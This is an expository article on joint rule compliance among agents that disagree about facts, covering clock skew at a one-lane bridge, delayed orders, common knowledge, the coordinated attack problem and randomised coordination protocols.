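# Rule compliance among AI agents that disagree about shared facts

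## How agents that each obey a rule can break it together

Many rules for machines are conditional, meaning that they require or forbid an action only when the time or the state of the world meets a stated condition. For example, a warehouse robot may use a corridor only during its own time slot, and a software agent must drop an old instruction once its owner revises it. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) represents such a rule as a triple of a deontic type (obligation or prohibition), a condition and an action. One of its examples forbids robots to enter occupied offices.

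Whether a rule's condition holds is a fact about the world, but an agent can judge it only from its clock, its sensors and the messages it has received. Halpern and Moses (1990) observed in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that designers normally state a distributed system's task in terms of its global behaviour, while each processor can act only on local information. Several agents can therefore each follow a rule as they see it and still break it together. Joint compliance means that their combined behaviour satisfies the rule given the actual facts, whatever each of them believes.

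### Two clocks and a one-lane bridge

Suppose delivery robots share a one-lane bridge. Eastbound robots may enter in even minutes and westbound robots in odd ones. A crossing takes 10 seconds, and two robots on the bridge cannot see each other in time to stop. At any moment, their clocks differ by up to 2 seconds, a difference engineers call clock skew.

The timetable can fail even with perfect clocks. An eastbound robot that enters at 12:00:59 is within its minute, but it is still on the bridge when a westbound robot enters at 12:01:00. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, call a law useful if following it completely eliminates the unwanted outcome, and by that test the timetable is not useful. Requiring every robot to be off the bridge by the end of its minute fixes this. Robots can then enter no later than second 50, and opposing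 crossings never overlap if all robots share one clock.

Now give the eastbound robot, E, a correct clock, and the westbound robot, W, a clock that stands 2 seconds ahead.

- At 12:00:50 E's clock reads 12:00:50. E enters at the last permitted moment.
- At 12:00:58 E has covered eight tenths of the bridge. W's clock reads 12:01:00, an odd minute, and W enters.
- At 12:00:59 they meet, a tenth of the way in from the eastern end.

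Each robot's log shows that it entered the bridge during its own slot. But by the actual time, W was on the bridge in an even minute, so the robots together broke the rule.

When W's clock is ahead, only the change from eastbound to westbound traffic is dangerous. At the next change, W leaves 2 seconds early, which opens a gap. If W's clock is behind, the other change is dangerous instead, so an error in either direction can cause a crash. The crash also requires both robots to use the edges of their slots (E must enter after 12:00:48), so a short trial could easily miss it. A guard interval around each change, during which no robot enters, can compensate for the clock difference.

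E and W stay apart as long as their clocks agree, even if both clocks are wrong. If both ran exactly one minute fast, E and W would technically break the timetable on every crossing but would never meet.

Railways once ran single-track lines in much this way. On August 12, 1853, two Providence & Worcester Railroad trains collided head-on in Rhode Island, killing 14 people. According to ABA Journal's *Nov. 18, 1883*, the conductor of one train had consulted a watch borrowed from a milkman, which the company had never inspected and nobody had properly set to company time. The coroner's inquest found it two minutes slow. The conductor had not fully obeyed the rules either, because even by that watch he had only four minutes to clear a stretch for which the timetable required five. Within days, the Boston and Providence Railroad ordered its staff to set every company clock and watch two minutes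 later than a public clock in Boston. Such an offset does no harm as long as all the company's clocks and watches share it.

### A flood mark and a late message

In the next case, the clocks are perfect and the bridge closes whenever the river is above the 40-centimetre mark. The true level is 41, but E's sensor reads 39 and W's reads 42. W waits, while E drives onto the closed bridge, having obeyed the rule according to the only reading it had.

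E and W can avoid colliding as long as their clocks match each other, but a rule about the river needs readings that match the river. If the true level had been 39.5, the same two readings would still have disagreed, but neither robot would have broken the rule and W would only have been delayed. If both sensors had read 39 with the river at 41, the robots would have agreed and both would have broken the rule.

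A badly mounted sensor is an ordinary cause of such a difference. A worse one is a shared gauge that sends 39 to E and 42 to W. This is a Byzantine fault, in which an agent or component may behave arbitrarily and may send different messages to different agents. *Distributed Computability in Byzantine Asynchronous Systems* (2013) credits the model to Lamport, Shostak and Pease and allows faulty parts to be malicious and to collude. *Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Causal Ordering* (2026) contrasts it with a crash fault, in which a process stops. A gauge that has stopped is easier to handle because it sends no false readings.

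In the last version, the clocks and sensors both work, but one robot receives an order late. E enters the bridge at 12:00:50. At 12:00:55 the operator closes the bridge and radios both robots to keep off it or, if already on it, to stop where they are, regardless of the timetable. E receives the order at once and stops halfway across. W still hasn't received it when its slot opens at 12:01:00, so W enters and runs into E.

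How late W's copy can arrive depends on the network. *The security of the Coordicide* (2022) defines synchronous communication as communication in which every message arrives within a known finite time Δ. If Δ is 5 seconds, the operator can date the order 5 seconds ahead, and every robot will have it when it takes effect. Under asynchronous communication, a message arrives eventually, but the delay has no bound, so the operator can't pick a date late enough to guarantee that every robot will have the order in time. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) also assumes in the asynchronous model that there are no hardware clocks, or none with a bound on their drift.

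Halpern and Moses supply the vocabulary for W's predicament. An agent's view is everything it has to go on at a moment: its starting information, observations, messages and clock reading. Write r for a run, meaning one complete course of events, and v(i, r, t) for the view of agent i at time t in that run. Then:

> Agent i knows a fact at (r, t) exactly when the fact holds at every (r′, t′) for which v(i, r′, t′) = v(i, r, t).

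At 12:01:00, W has the same view whether an order is on its way or the operator has sent nothing, so a robot that follows a fixed program must do the same thing in both cases. Knowledge in this sense is always true, so a robot that entered only when it knew the bridge was open would never break the closure rule. But on an asynchronous network it would never enter, because an order might always be in transit.

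E could pass the order on to W. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) describes a similar case in which one agent knows that a patient is allergic to a drug, a second agent has to decide whether to give it, and the first ought to speak up. But in that case the first agent also knows that the second is unaware of the allergy. E may not know that W is unaware of the order, and its warning would travel over the same slow network.

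Real vehicles have failed on both kinds of condition. In April 2026, driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones on six occasions without recognising the closures, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator. The same month, an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded road that it might be unable to cross and carried on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Only the closures resemble the bridge, because in the flood the car detected the danger but responded wrongly, and better information about the water would not obviously have helped.

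### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about rules

E and W accept the same rules and want the same outcome. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls failures among agents with the same goal "miscoordination" and failures among agents with different goals "conflict". The bridge case is miscoordination, but the term also covers many failures that have nothing to do with facts.

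In their own driving experiment, for example, they trained one GPT-3.5 model on the US convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both models received descriptions of the scene from the same vision model, but they disagreed about the rule. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, though greater ability would not by itself reveal which convention an unfamiliar car follows.

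Agents may also know different parts of the rulebook. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which each language-model agent in a workflow knew only its own department's data policies, so the HR manager knew that salaries were confidential but the senior engineer did not. All eight frontier models committed violations, at rates from 14% to 98%. The remedy in that case is to spread or centralise knowledge of the policies, but this would not help two robots with different clocks.

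A group can fail even when its agents agree on the facts. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) describes a hypothetical case with two equally creditworthy groups of loan applicants, one of which has thin credit files and therefore more uncertain measurements. A component that scores conservatively can treat applicants with the same score alike and pass its own check on every decision, while approval rates for the two groups drift further apart than the collective rule allows. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows more generally that some pairs of agents form an unsafe system even though each agent is safe alone on every input. The timetable's hole at second 59 is another such case, since the clocks did not cause it.

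### Compliance by belief and compliance by fact

When W drove onto the closed bridge, it broke the closure rule, though it was complying given what it believed. Logicians have mostly studied this gap between fact and belief as a question of when to excuse an agent. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) starts from the idea that doctors ought to stop a patient's bleeding but should be excused if they don't know how. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) holds an agent or a group blamable for an outcome only if it came about and they knew how to prevent it; holding them responsible whether or not they knew how is strict liability. W is blameless on either account, but it still ran into E, and joint compliance is concerned with that collision rather than with blame.

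Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, turn the two standards into two numbers. ("Doxastic" means concerning belief, "deontic" concerning obligation.) In their notation O(x | c) makes action x obligatory given condition c, and F(x | c) makes it forbidden given c. Each norm n has a weight v(n), a positive whole number. A decision violates an obligation in force if c holds and the agent does not do x, and it violates a prohibition in force if c holds and the agent does x. Each decision then has two scores:

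- The objective count is the total weight of the norms that the decision violates on the actual facts.
- The subjective count is the largest such total across all the situations compatible with the agent's beliefs.

The agent looks for the decision with the lowest count. Engesser and Ciabattoni call this the Doxastic Norm Compliance Optimization Problem.

In their example, an emergency vehicle is coming up behind an autonomous car. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right if an emergency vehicle approaches. Another, with weight 2, forbids moving right if a cyclist is there. The car correctly believes that the emergency vehicle is coming and has no belief about a cyclist.

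| Decision | Objective count, no cyclist | Objective count, cyclist present | Subjective count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Given what the car believes, staying is the best decision whether or not the cyclist exists. But if the road is empty, staying is not the best decision given the facts, because the car needlessly blocks an ambulance.

The result depends heavily on judging actions by their worst case. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject the best case as unrealistic, and an average as unjustified because the possible situations need not be equally likely. If a car had a usable probability p that a cyclist is present, it would compare an expected loss of 2p for moving with a certain loss of 1 for staying, and would move whenever p was below one half.

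The subjective and objective counts are equal for every decision, and the best decisions are therefore the same, if the problem is local and truthful and every available decision is logically consistent with the facts and norms. A problem is local if every norm's condition refers only to the agent's own beliefs, and if the agent either controls or has a settled belief about whether the norm is in force and whether its content is fulfilled. A problem is truthful if none of the agent's beliefs about fixed facts is false. An agent in a truthful problem can still lack beliefs about some facts, so the car may have no belief about the cyclist.

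Engesser and Ciabattoni reword the example to make it local. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist. It must not move right if it cannot rule out a cyclist. Both norms now have a weight of 1. If the road is empty but the car is still unsure whether there is a cyclist, moving right carries a penalty of 1 and staying carries a penalty of 0 by either standard.

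This is useful in practice because local problems translate efficiently into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem with good solvers. But the car behaves as it did before, and the ambulance is still stuck. The objective cost of staying fell from 1 to 0 because the norm changed. The rewording can also hide worse outcomes. If a car firmly and wrongly believed the road was clear, it would move right into the cyclist, and under the paper's definitions this would not violate the reworded prohibition by either count, because the prohibition's condition concerns what the car considers possible. The truthfulness assumption excludes this case, but a designer who words rules this way still has to check whether the agents' beliefs are accurate.

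### What the other robot believes

The same rewording partly works for the bridge. In the clock version, W enters falsely believing that the minute is odd, so truthfulness fails and the result does not apply. The late message is a harder case because nobody believes anything false.

Suppose the closure rule binds a robot only if it believes that the operator has closed the bridge. E correctly believes this and stops. W has no belief either way and enters in its slot. The robots collide, even though each robot's problem is local and truthful and each scores zero by both counts. A stricter wording that forbids entry to any robot that cannot rule out a closure prevents the collision. But on an asynchronous network it also keeps all robots off the bridge permanently, because none can ever rule out a closure.

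If E's copy of the order is also late and nothing changes for W, E drives on and leaves the bridge at 12:01:00, just as W enters. The operator's closure has failed, but the robots do not collide. W sees, believes and does the same things as in the crash, so the two cases cannot be told apart from W's beliefs and decision alone. If the order reaches both robots in time, E stops and W stays off the bridge. If it reaches only W, E drives clear while W waits. Of these four cases, only the one in which the order has reached E but not W by 12:01:00 ends in a collision, and neither robot can tell from its own messages whether it is in that case.

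A further norm could forbid W to enter while E is on the bridge. Whether E is there at 12:01:00 depends on whether E has heard the order, so W would need a belief about what E believes. E likewise needs a belief about what W believes. If E suspected that W had not heard, it would do better to disobey the order and drive clear, which takes only 5 more seconds. Each robot's best decision depends on the other's, and reasoning about each other's beliefs leads towards common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

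Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic can express beliefs about beliefs, but their optimisation problem has a single acting agent and treats everyone else's actions as fixed facts. They leave the case where several agents decide at once, while reasoning about one another's beliefs and intended actions, to future work.

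## Why acting at the same moment requires common knowledge

The strictest conditional rule for a group requires that either all members change their behaviour at the same moment or none do. For instance, two robots carrying a sheet of glass must let go together, because the sheet breaks if only one does. The robots can avoid breaking it by never letting go, but then they can never put it down.

### Coordinated attack

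Computer scientists study such rules through the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray described in 1978. It was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable, as Lehnherr and Rajsbaum note in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026).

Two divisions of an army, under generals A and B, camp on two hills with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at once they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no prior plan, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. The trip normally takes an hour, but the messenger may get lost or be captured.

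A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A will not attack yet. B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives. But B can't tell whether A has received it, and knows that A will not attack without it, so B waits for A to acknowledge the acknowledgement. The same uncertainty arises with each further acknowledgement, so neither attacks even though every message arrives.

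The story covers only one way of exchanging messages. Halpern and Moses give an induction that covers all of them. They assume that each general follows a fixed program without random choices, that any message may go missing, and that neither general attacks if no message arrives. Take any protocol that never leads to a lone attack. Under that protocol the generals never attack at all, however many messages arrive:

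- **No messages arrive.** By assumption, nobody attacks.
- **From k messages to k + 1.** Suppose the generals never attack after k or fewer deliveries, but do attack in some run after k + 1. Say the last message to arrive went from A to B. Now take a second run that is the same up to that arrival, except that this message and all later ones go missing. A receives the same messages in both runs, so A attacks in the second run too. Since the protocol never leads to a lone attack, B must also attack. But only k messages arrived in the second run, which contradicts the supposition.

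Dropping the third assumption and letting the generals attack by default does not avoid the problem. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), a set of lecture notes by James Aspnes, shows this with a version in which each general starts with a preference to attack or to retreat. The generals must reach the same decision (agreement) within a bounded number of rounds (termination). If they have the same preference and every message arrives, they must act on that preference (validity).

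The proof starts from the case in which both generals prefer to attack, every message arrives, and both attack. If the last message is lost, its sender cannot tell and still attacks, and agreement requires the other general to attack too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message in turn, so both attack even when no messages arrive. Neither general can then notice a change in the other's preference, so both still attack if first A and then B comes to prefer retreat. Restoring the messages one at a time does not change the decision either, so two generals who both prefer to retreat, and whose messages all arrive, must attack. This violates validity. Adding more generals does not make the problem easier.

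### A graph of what agents cannot tell apart

Halpern and Moses explain the failure with the same definition of knowledge that applied to the robots at the bridge. They call a run together with a time a point. Write φ for any fact. Then:

- Kᵢφ means that agent i knows φ.
- Eφ means that everyone in the group knows φ. E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and Eᵏφ repeats "everyone knows" k times.
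- Cφ means that φ is common knowledge, so that Eᵏφ holds for every k.

These operators can be pictured as a graph with a dot for every point and a line labelled i between any two dots at which agent i has the same view. Agent i knows φ at a dot if φ holds there and at every dot joined to it by an i-line. Eᵏφ holds at a dot if φ holds at every dot within k steps, along lines with any labels. Cφ holds if φ holds at every dot reachable in any finite number of steps. So φ is not common knowledge if it is false at even one reachable dot, however many steps away.

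For the generals' exchange of acknowledgements, take each possible run at dawn. The graph is a line:

> nothing sent —B— 0 delivered —A— 1 delivered —B— 2 delivered —A— 3 delivered — …

B has the same view whether A sent nothing or A's message went missing. A has the same view whether its own message or B's reply went missing, and each later pair of neighbouring cases on the line likewise looks the same to one of the generals. The fact "A has proposed an attack at dawn" is false only at the left end. After d deliveries the generals are d + 1 steps from that end, so Eᵈ of the proposal holds and Eᵈ⁺¹ does not. Each further delivery adds one step and one level. However many messages are delivered, the line still connects the generals' case to the left end, so the proposal never becomes common knowledge.

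Unlike the generals' problem, some tasks need only a finite level. In the muddy children puzzle, a father tells some children that at least one of them has mud on their forehead, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that their own is muddy. Each child sees only the others' foreheads. If k children are muddy, Eᵏ of the father's statement is enough for those k to answer yes at the k-th question. If two are muddy, each sees one muddy forehead before the father speaks, but neither knows that the other sees one. Once he has spoken, each also knows that the other knows someone is muddy, which gives them the E² they need.

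*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) shows that the generals' problem does not arise because common knowledge is defined by infinitely many separate facts, which no real machine can hold. If each agent has only finitely many possible states, common knowledge is equivalent to Eᵏ for some large enough k, and the generals cannot reach that level either.

### The two halves of the impossibility

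According to Halpern in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, the result follows because acting together requires common knowledge and agents in some settings cannot attain it.

The graph gives a short proof of the first claim. Suppose a protocol never leads to a lone attack, and both generals attack at some dot. If a line labeled A connects that dot to another, A has the same view at both, so A attacks at the second dot too, and B must attack with it. The same reasoning works for lines labeled B. Both generals therefore attack at every reachable dot, so the attack is common knowledge. The argument also applies to the robots with the sheet of glass, as long as they follow fixed programs.

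Common knowledge must also arise for all members of a group at the same instant, because no member can know that a fact is common knowledge while another does not. Fagin and colleagues prove, in general form, both this and the converse, that acting at the same moment requires common knowledge.

The second half of the argument compares any run with a silent run, which has the same starting conditions and clock readings but in which no message arrives. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages can go missing, a fact is common knowledge at a given time in the first run if and only if it is common knowledge at that time in the silent one. The proof again removes messages one at a time, latest first. Each removal leaves at least one agent's view unchanged, so a chain of lines connects the two runs. The generals don't attack in the silent run, so their attack is not common knowledge there or in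 any other run. By the first half, they therefore never attack.

The theorem still holds if every message eventually arrives but with no limit on the delay, because at any given moment a late message looks the same as a lost one. Robot W at the bridge was on an asynchronous network of this kind, where no protocol can make all the robots switch at the same moment in response to a new order.

### A message that takes one second or two

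A firm limit on the delay is still not enough if the exact delay is uncertain. Halpern and Moses show this with two agents called R2 and D2. In a version with round numbers, agent A radios an order to agent B, and it is common knowledge that the order always takes either one second or two to arrive. A sends the order at 12:00:00, but the order does not state when it was sent.

- B receives the order at 12:00:01 or 12:00:02 and knows at once that A has sent it.
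- At 12:00:02 A knows that B knows, because the two seconds are up.
- B can't be sure of that as soon as the order arrives. If it arrives at 12:00:02, A may have sent it at 12:00:01, in which case A will be unsure of its arrival until 12:00:03. B therefore has to wait one second after receiving it.
- A doesn't know when B's extra second began. Only at 12:00:03 does A know that B knows that A knows that B knows.

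Each further layer of "A knows that B knows" takes another second. By 12:01:00 there are 59 layers, but common knowledge requires infinitely many. If the order took either 100 or 101 seconds, the first layer would come later, but each further layer would still take one second. If the uncertainty were a nanosecond, layers would build up a billion times faster, but Fagin and colleagues point out that common knowledge would still never arise.

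In the graph, the lines lead step by step to later sending times. Suppose A sent the order at second 0 and it arrived at second 2. B cannot rule out that A sent it at second 1. In that case, A could not have ruled out that it arrived at second 3. If it had, B could not have ruled out that A sent it at second 2. The chain continues until it reaches a run in which A has not yet sent anything. The chain exists even if A and B read the same perfect clock, because B can use the clock to see when the order arrived but not when A sent it.

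Either of two changes would break the chain. If the order always took exactly two seconds, it would be common knowledge at 12:00:02 that A had sent it. The same would be true if A and B shared a clock and A wrote the sending time into the order. A still wouldn't know whether the order took one second or two, but both agents would know at the same instant that the two-second limit had passed.

Real systems can reduce this uncertainty but never remove it. Halpern and Moses argue that practically every distributed system has "temporal imprecision". Roughly, this means that one agent's whole history could have happened slightly later while everyone else's stayed the same, and no agent could tell the difference. Small variations in start-up and message delivery times are enough to produce this imprecision. In a system that has it, no fact becomes common knowledge unless it was common knowledge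 at the start.

Taken literally, this applies to people too, yet people make agreements and act on them. Fagin and colleagues offer two ways to resolve the paradox. One is to require something weaker than exact simultaneity, which needs only a correspondingly weaker form of common knowledge. The other is to describe time more coarsely. If each child in the puzzle needs between 8 and 10 milliseconds to take in what the father says, a model in which they all hear him at once is not strictly accurate, but the children still give the right answers. The model would be inadequate if they had to answer at exactly the same instant.

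A designer can test any conditional rule the same way, by adding the small timing differences to the model and checking whether the agents still satisfy the rule. If the sheet of glass survives a gap of a few milliseconds, the designer can leave such gaps out of the model. Leaving two seconds of clock skew out of the bridge model would hide the collision.

### What the theorems do not rule out

The theorems concern facts that become common knowledge through communication. Several other sources remain:

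- **Facts built in beforehand.** A fact that holds in every possible run is common knowledge from the start, since no dot in the graph contradicts it. A rulebook that a designer installs in every agent before launch can have this status. Halpern and Moses compare it to the meaning of a red light among licensed drivers.
- **A shared memory.** If the agents' knowledge consists of what is in one memory that they all read, then whatever one agent knows is common knowledge.
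- **Perfectly synchronised clocks.** At five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock. This agrees with the theorem about silent runs, because it would be just as true if no message had arrived.

Generals with perfect clocks and a built-in plan to attack at dawn could therefore attack together without sending any messages. The bridge timetable also relies on clocks and a built-in plan, so clock skew can disrupt it but lost messages cannot. The operator's closure order is not part of that plan, so the robots also need a limit on how late the order can arrive.

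If every message arrives within 5 seconds, a robot that has heard nothing knows that the operator sent no order more than 5 seconds ago. Ben-Zvi (2011), in the thesis *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems*, studies systems with such time limits in detail and treats the passage of time as a second source of information alongside messages. A group that must respond simultaneously to an event still has to gain common knowledge. Ben-Zvi identifies the pattern of messages and time limits that this requires and calls it a "centibroom".

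### Accepting a small risk of a split decision

Without these aids, a designer can accept a small chance that one agent acts alone. Suppose the enemy catches each messenger independently with probability one in ten. A can send six messengers with the order to attack at dawn and then attack whether or not they arrive, while B attacks if at least one arrives. A attacks alone only if the enemy catches all six, which has a one in a million chance of happening.

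Halpern and Moses consider such protocols straightforward under suitable assumptions about delivery, but Halpern warns that the probabilities are often very hard to determine. In practice, congestion frequently causes messages to go missing, and a congested link may well lose all six.

Varghese and Lynch designed an algorithm that makes no assumption about how often messages go missing. The agents exchange messages for R rounds, and an imaginary adversary chooses which ones arrive, without seeing the agents' random choices. If any agent is unwilling to act, none may act. If all are willing and every message arrives, all must act. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* sets out the procedure:

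1. Each agent keeps an "information level", which starts at 0. It rises to 1 when the agent has heard from every other agent, directly or through others, and to k + 1 when the agent has heard that all the others have reached at least level k.
2. One agent draws a whole number from 1 to R at random, called the key, and includes it in its messages. The others pass it on.
3. After round R, an agent acts if it knows the key, its level is at least as high as the key, and it knows that all the agents are willing.

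At the end, any two agents' levels differ by at most one. The adversary controls the levels but cannot see the key, so the agents split only if the key happens to equal the higher of the two levels. The chance of that is at most 1/R. For two willing agents and ten rounds, the rule gives these results:

| Messages that arrive | Final levels | Both act | Only one acts | Neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
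| All | 10 and 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All in rounds 1–4, then one of the two in round 5 | 5 and 4 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| All in rounds 1–4, then none | 4 and 4 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| None | 0 and 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

More rounds make a split less likely, but they also make the agents less likely to act if the link fails early. In the second row, using 100 rounds instead of ten reduces the risk of a split from 10% to 1% and the chance that both act from 40% to 4%.

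No algorithm can avoid this trade-off. Varghese and Lynch proved that the worst-case risk of a split is at least 1/(R + 1), slightly below the worst-case risk of their algorithm. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raised the bound to 1/R, so the algorithm is optimal. In the argument for two willing agents, p and q, let ε be the highest risk of a split that the rule allows.

If every message arrives, both agents act with certainty. Now suppose the last message to q is lost. p doesn't notice and still acts with certainty, so q must act with probability at least 1 − ε, or p would act alone with probability greater than ε. Suppose the last message to p is lost too. q doesn't notice, so its probability of acting is still at least 1 − ε. Now no message arrives in the last round, and the lower bound on q's probability of acting has dropped from 1 to 1 − ε.

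We then remove the messages from the previous round in the same way, with the roles of p and q swapped, and continue back to the first round. When no messages arrive, one of the agents still acts with probability at least 1 − Rε. But that agent has heard nothing and can't rule out that the other is unwilling, so it must not act. Therefore 1 − Rε is at most 0, and ε is at least 1/R. The older proof in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* gives a slightly weaker bound because it allows an agent that has heard nothing to act with probability up to ε.

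With this protection against arbitrary losses, reducing the risk to one in a million takes a million rounds, or nearly three hours at 10 milliseconds each. The general who faced independent losses at a known rate needed only six messengers.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also show that an agent's information level measures the depth of its knowledge about what everyone knows. Let φ describe which agents were willing at the start. An agent p has level n ≥ 1 when KₚEⁿ⁻¹φ holds and KₚEⁿφ does not. An agent running the algorithm therefore acts once this depth reaches a random threshold. A fixed threshold would fail, because the adversary could stop the messages when one agent had reached it and the other was one level short. A random threshold would fail in the same way if the adversary could read the key.

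The 1/R bound applies when the adversary can block every message. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also consider a network in which at least one of two agents receives the other's message in every round. The chain of runs from near-silence to full delivery then grows roughly as 3ᴿ instead of in proportion to R, and the lower bound on the risk of a split shrinks to a constant times 3⁻ᴿ. They give no algorithm that achieves a risk this low, but they suggest that agents on such a network might need fewer rounds to decide.

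## What suffices when agents may act at slightly different times

Few rules require agents to act at the same instant. The robots at the bridge only have to cross one after the other, and a team that must drop an old objective can often tolerate a delay before everyone has dropped it. The agents still need to know something about one another, but less than common knowledge, and they can gain this weaker knowledge over many real networks.

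### Acting in order

*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) starts from the principle that if a fact must hold whenever an agent takes an action, the agent must know that fact whenever it takes that action. Otherwise the agent would also act in some situation that looked the same to it but in which the fact was false, as W did when the closure order was late.

For example, a bank may require a cash machine to pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. If the machine loses its connection to the bank, it has to turn away Alice, who has enough money. The bank's rule doesn't mention what the machine knows, but a machine that paid Alice without checking would also pay customers who had nothing.

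If the fact is another agent's action, the principle requires an agent to know what another agent knew. Suppose W may enter the bridge only after E has left, and E may enter only after the operator has opened the bridge for the day. W must then know that E has left, and therefore that E knew about the opening. A third robot that has to follow W must know that W knew this. Ben-Zvi proves that agents need at least this kind of nested knowledge to respond to an event in a fixed order. It has only one layer per agent in the sequence, so a chain of messages can provide it.

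E can radio "I have left", and W can enter once it hears this. Neither robot needs a clock, so the 2-second clock difference that caused the original crash no longer matters. The message's delay doesn't matter either. If the message is lost, W waits forever, but the robots don't collide.

### Three weaker forms of common knowledge

Other rules set a time limit. Halpern and Moses define the knowledge that these rules need by changing one part of the definition of common knowledge. They first write common knowledge of a fact φ as an equation:

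> X = E(φ and X)

Common knowledge of φ is a state X that holds exactly when everyone knows that φ and X both hold. An impossible state also meets this condition, because nobody can know that it holds. Common knowledge is therefore defined as the greatest fixed point, meaning the solution that every other solution implies.

Replacing E ("everyone knows") with something weaker gives three other states:

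- For epsilon-common knowledge, there must be a stretch of ε time units, including the present, in which each agent knows the fact at some moment.
- For eventual common knowledge, each agent must know the fact at some moment in the run.
- For timestamped common knowledge, each agent must know the fact when its own clock reads a stated time T.

Epsilon-common knowledge arises when all the agents receive every broadcast within ε of one another. An agent that receives a broadcast then knows that the others receive it within ε of that moment, and that they can reason in the same way. For example, agent A's order might take either one second or two to reach agent B. The order never becomes common knowledge, but if B acts as soon as it receives the order and A acts one and a half seconds after sending it, they always act half a second apart.

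Timestamped common knowledge arises when message delay and the difference between clocks both have known limits. Suppose messages take at most 5 seconds and any two clocks differ by at most 2. When its clock reads 12:00:55, the operator's computer orders each robot to close the bridge at 12:01:02 by the robot's own clock. The order arrives by 12:01:00 on the operator's clock, when no robot's clock can read later than 12:01:02. Every robot therefore has the order in time and knows that the others do too. They obey it within 2 seconds of one another.

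The strength of timestamped common knowledge depends on how closely the agents' clocks agree. Halpern and Moses prove that it is equivalent to ordinary common knowledge at time T if all the clocks agree exactly. If the clocks stay within ε of one another, it implies epsilon-common knowledge, and if each clock reads T at some point, it implies eventual common knowledge. A count of steps can also serve as the clock. Agents that work through a protocol in phases can have timestamped common knowledge of a decision at "the end of phase 3" even if they finish that phase at different times.

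Agents can reach eventual common knowledge as long as the network delivers every message, however late. Eventual common knowledge is enough for a rule such as "drop the old objective once it is revised", provided no harm results when some agents pursue the old objective long after others have dropped it.

### What unreliable and unbounded networks cannot provide

Agents on a network with no limit on message delay cannot gain epsilon-common knowledge of a new order. Halpern and Moses prove this by removing messages one at a time, as in the coordinated attack problem. Therefore, no protocol on such a network can ensure that the agents respond to an order within a fixed time of one another, however long that time is.

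If messages can be lost, even eventual coordination fails. Suppose that whenever one general attacks, the other must attack eventually, perhaps days later, and that, as before, neither attacks if no messages arrive. Halpern and Moses show that under any protocol that guarantees this, neither general ever attacks.

This result also explains why these states are defined by an equation rather than a list of layers. Suppose the generals acknowledge each other's messages forever and every message happens to arrive. Then everyone will eventually know that A favours an attack, everyone will eventually know that everyone will eventually know it, and so on through every layer. But A's preference never becomes eventual common knowledge, and the generals still can't safely act on it.

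A failure of communication can become epsilon-common knowledge over an unreliable link. In another of Halpern and Moses's examples, two agents with perfectly synchronised clocks send each other "OK" at every tick, as long as all earlier messages have arrived on time. If one goes missing, the agent that expected it stops sending, and the other notices one tick later. Both then know from the missing messages alone that something has failed. Agents can therefore follow a rule to stop when the messages stop, even over a link too unreliable for them ever to follow a rule that both start when a message arrives.

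### Minimum and maximum gaps

Epsilon-common knowledge sets the same time limit for all agents, but many rules do not. *Timely Coordination in a Multi-Agent System* (Gonczarowski, 2012) gives the example of a storage company with two servers. At first, any change that a user makes must appear on both servers within 100 milliseconds of each other. This tight coordination slows both servers, and customers near server 2 complain. The company might speed up server 2 by letting changes appear on server 1 up to 300 milliseconds after they appear on server 2, while still requiring changes to appear on server 2 no more than 100 milliseconds after they appear on server 1.

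Gonczarowski and Moses (2013), in *Timely Common Knowledge*, study rules of this kind in general. Each rule gives a number δ(i, j) for every ordered pair of agents (i, j). If i acts at time t, j must act no later than t + δ(i, j). When δ(i, j) is negative, j must have acted at least |δ(i, j)| before i, so the same notation covers minimum gaps.

Their main example is a robotic car wash. Robot L washes the left side of a car in 4 minutes, and robot R, an older model, washes the right side in 6. Robot D dries the car. It must start after both sides are clean but no more than 5 minutes after the first side is, or the water will leave stains. It follows that R must start no more than 3 minutes after L, and L no more than 7 minutes after R. Each robot then has its own condition for starting:

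- L must know that the car is there, that R's condition will hold no later than 3 minutes from now, and that D's will hold no later than 9 minutes from now.
- R must know that the car is there, that L's condition will hold no later than 7 minutes from now, and that D's will hold no later than 11 minutes from now.
- D must know that the car is there, that L's condition held at least 4 minutes ago, and that R's held at least 6 minutes ago.

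The three conditions refer to one another, so Gonczarowski and Moses solve them together and take the greatest fixed point, which they call timely common knowledge. If every robot starts as soon as its own condition holds, the robots follow the rule, and no other protocol would let them start sooner.

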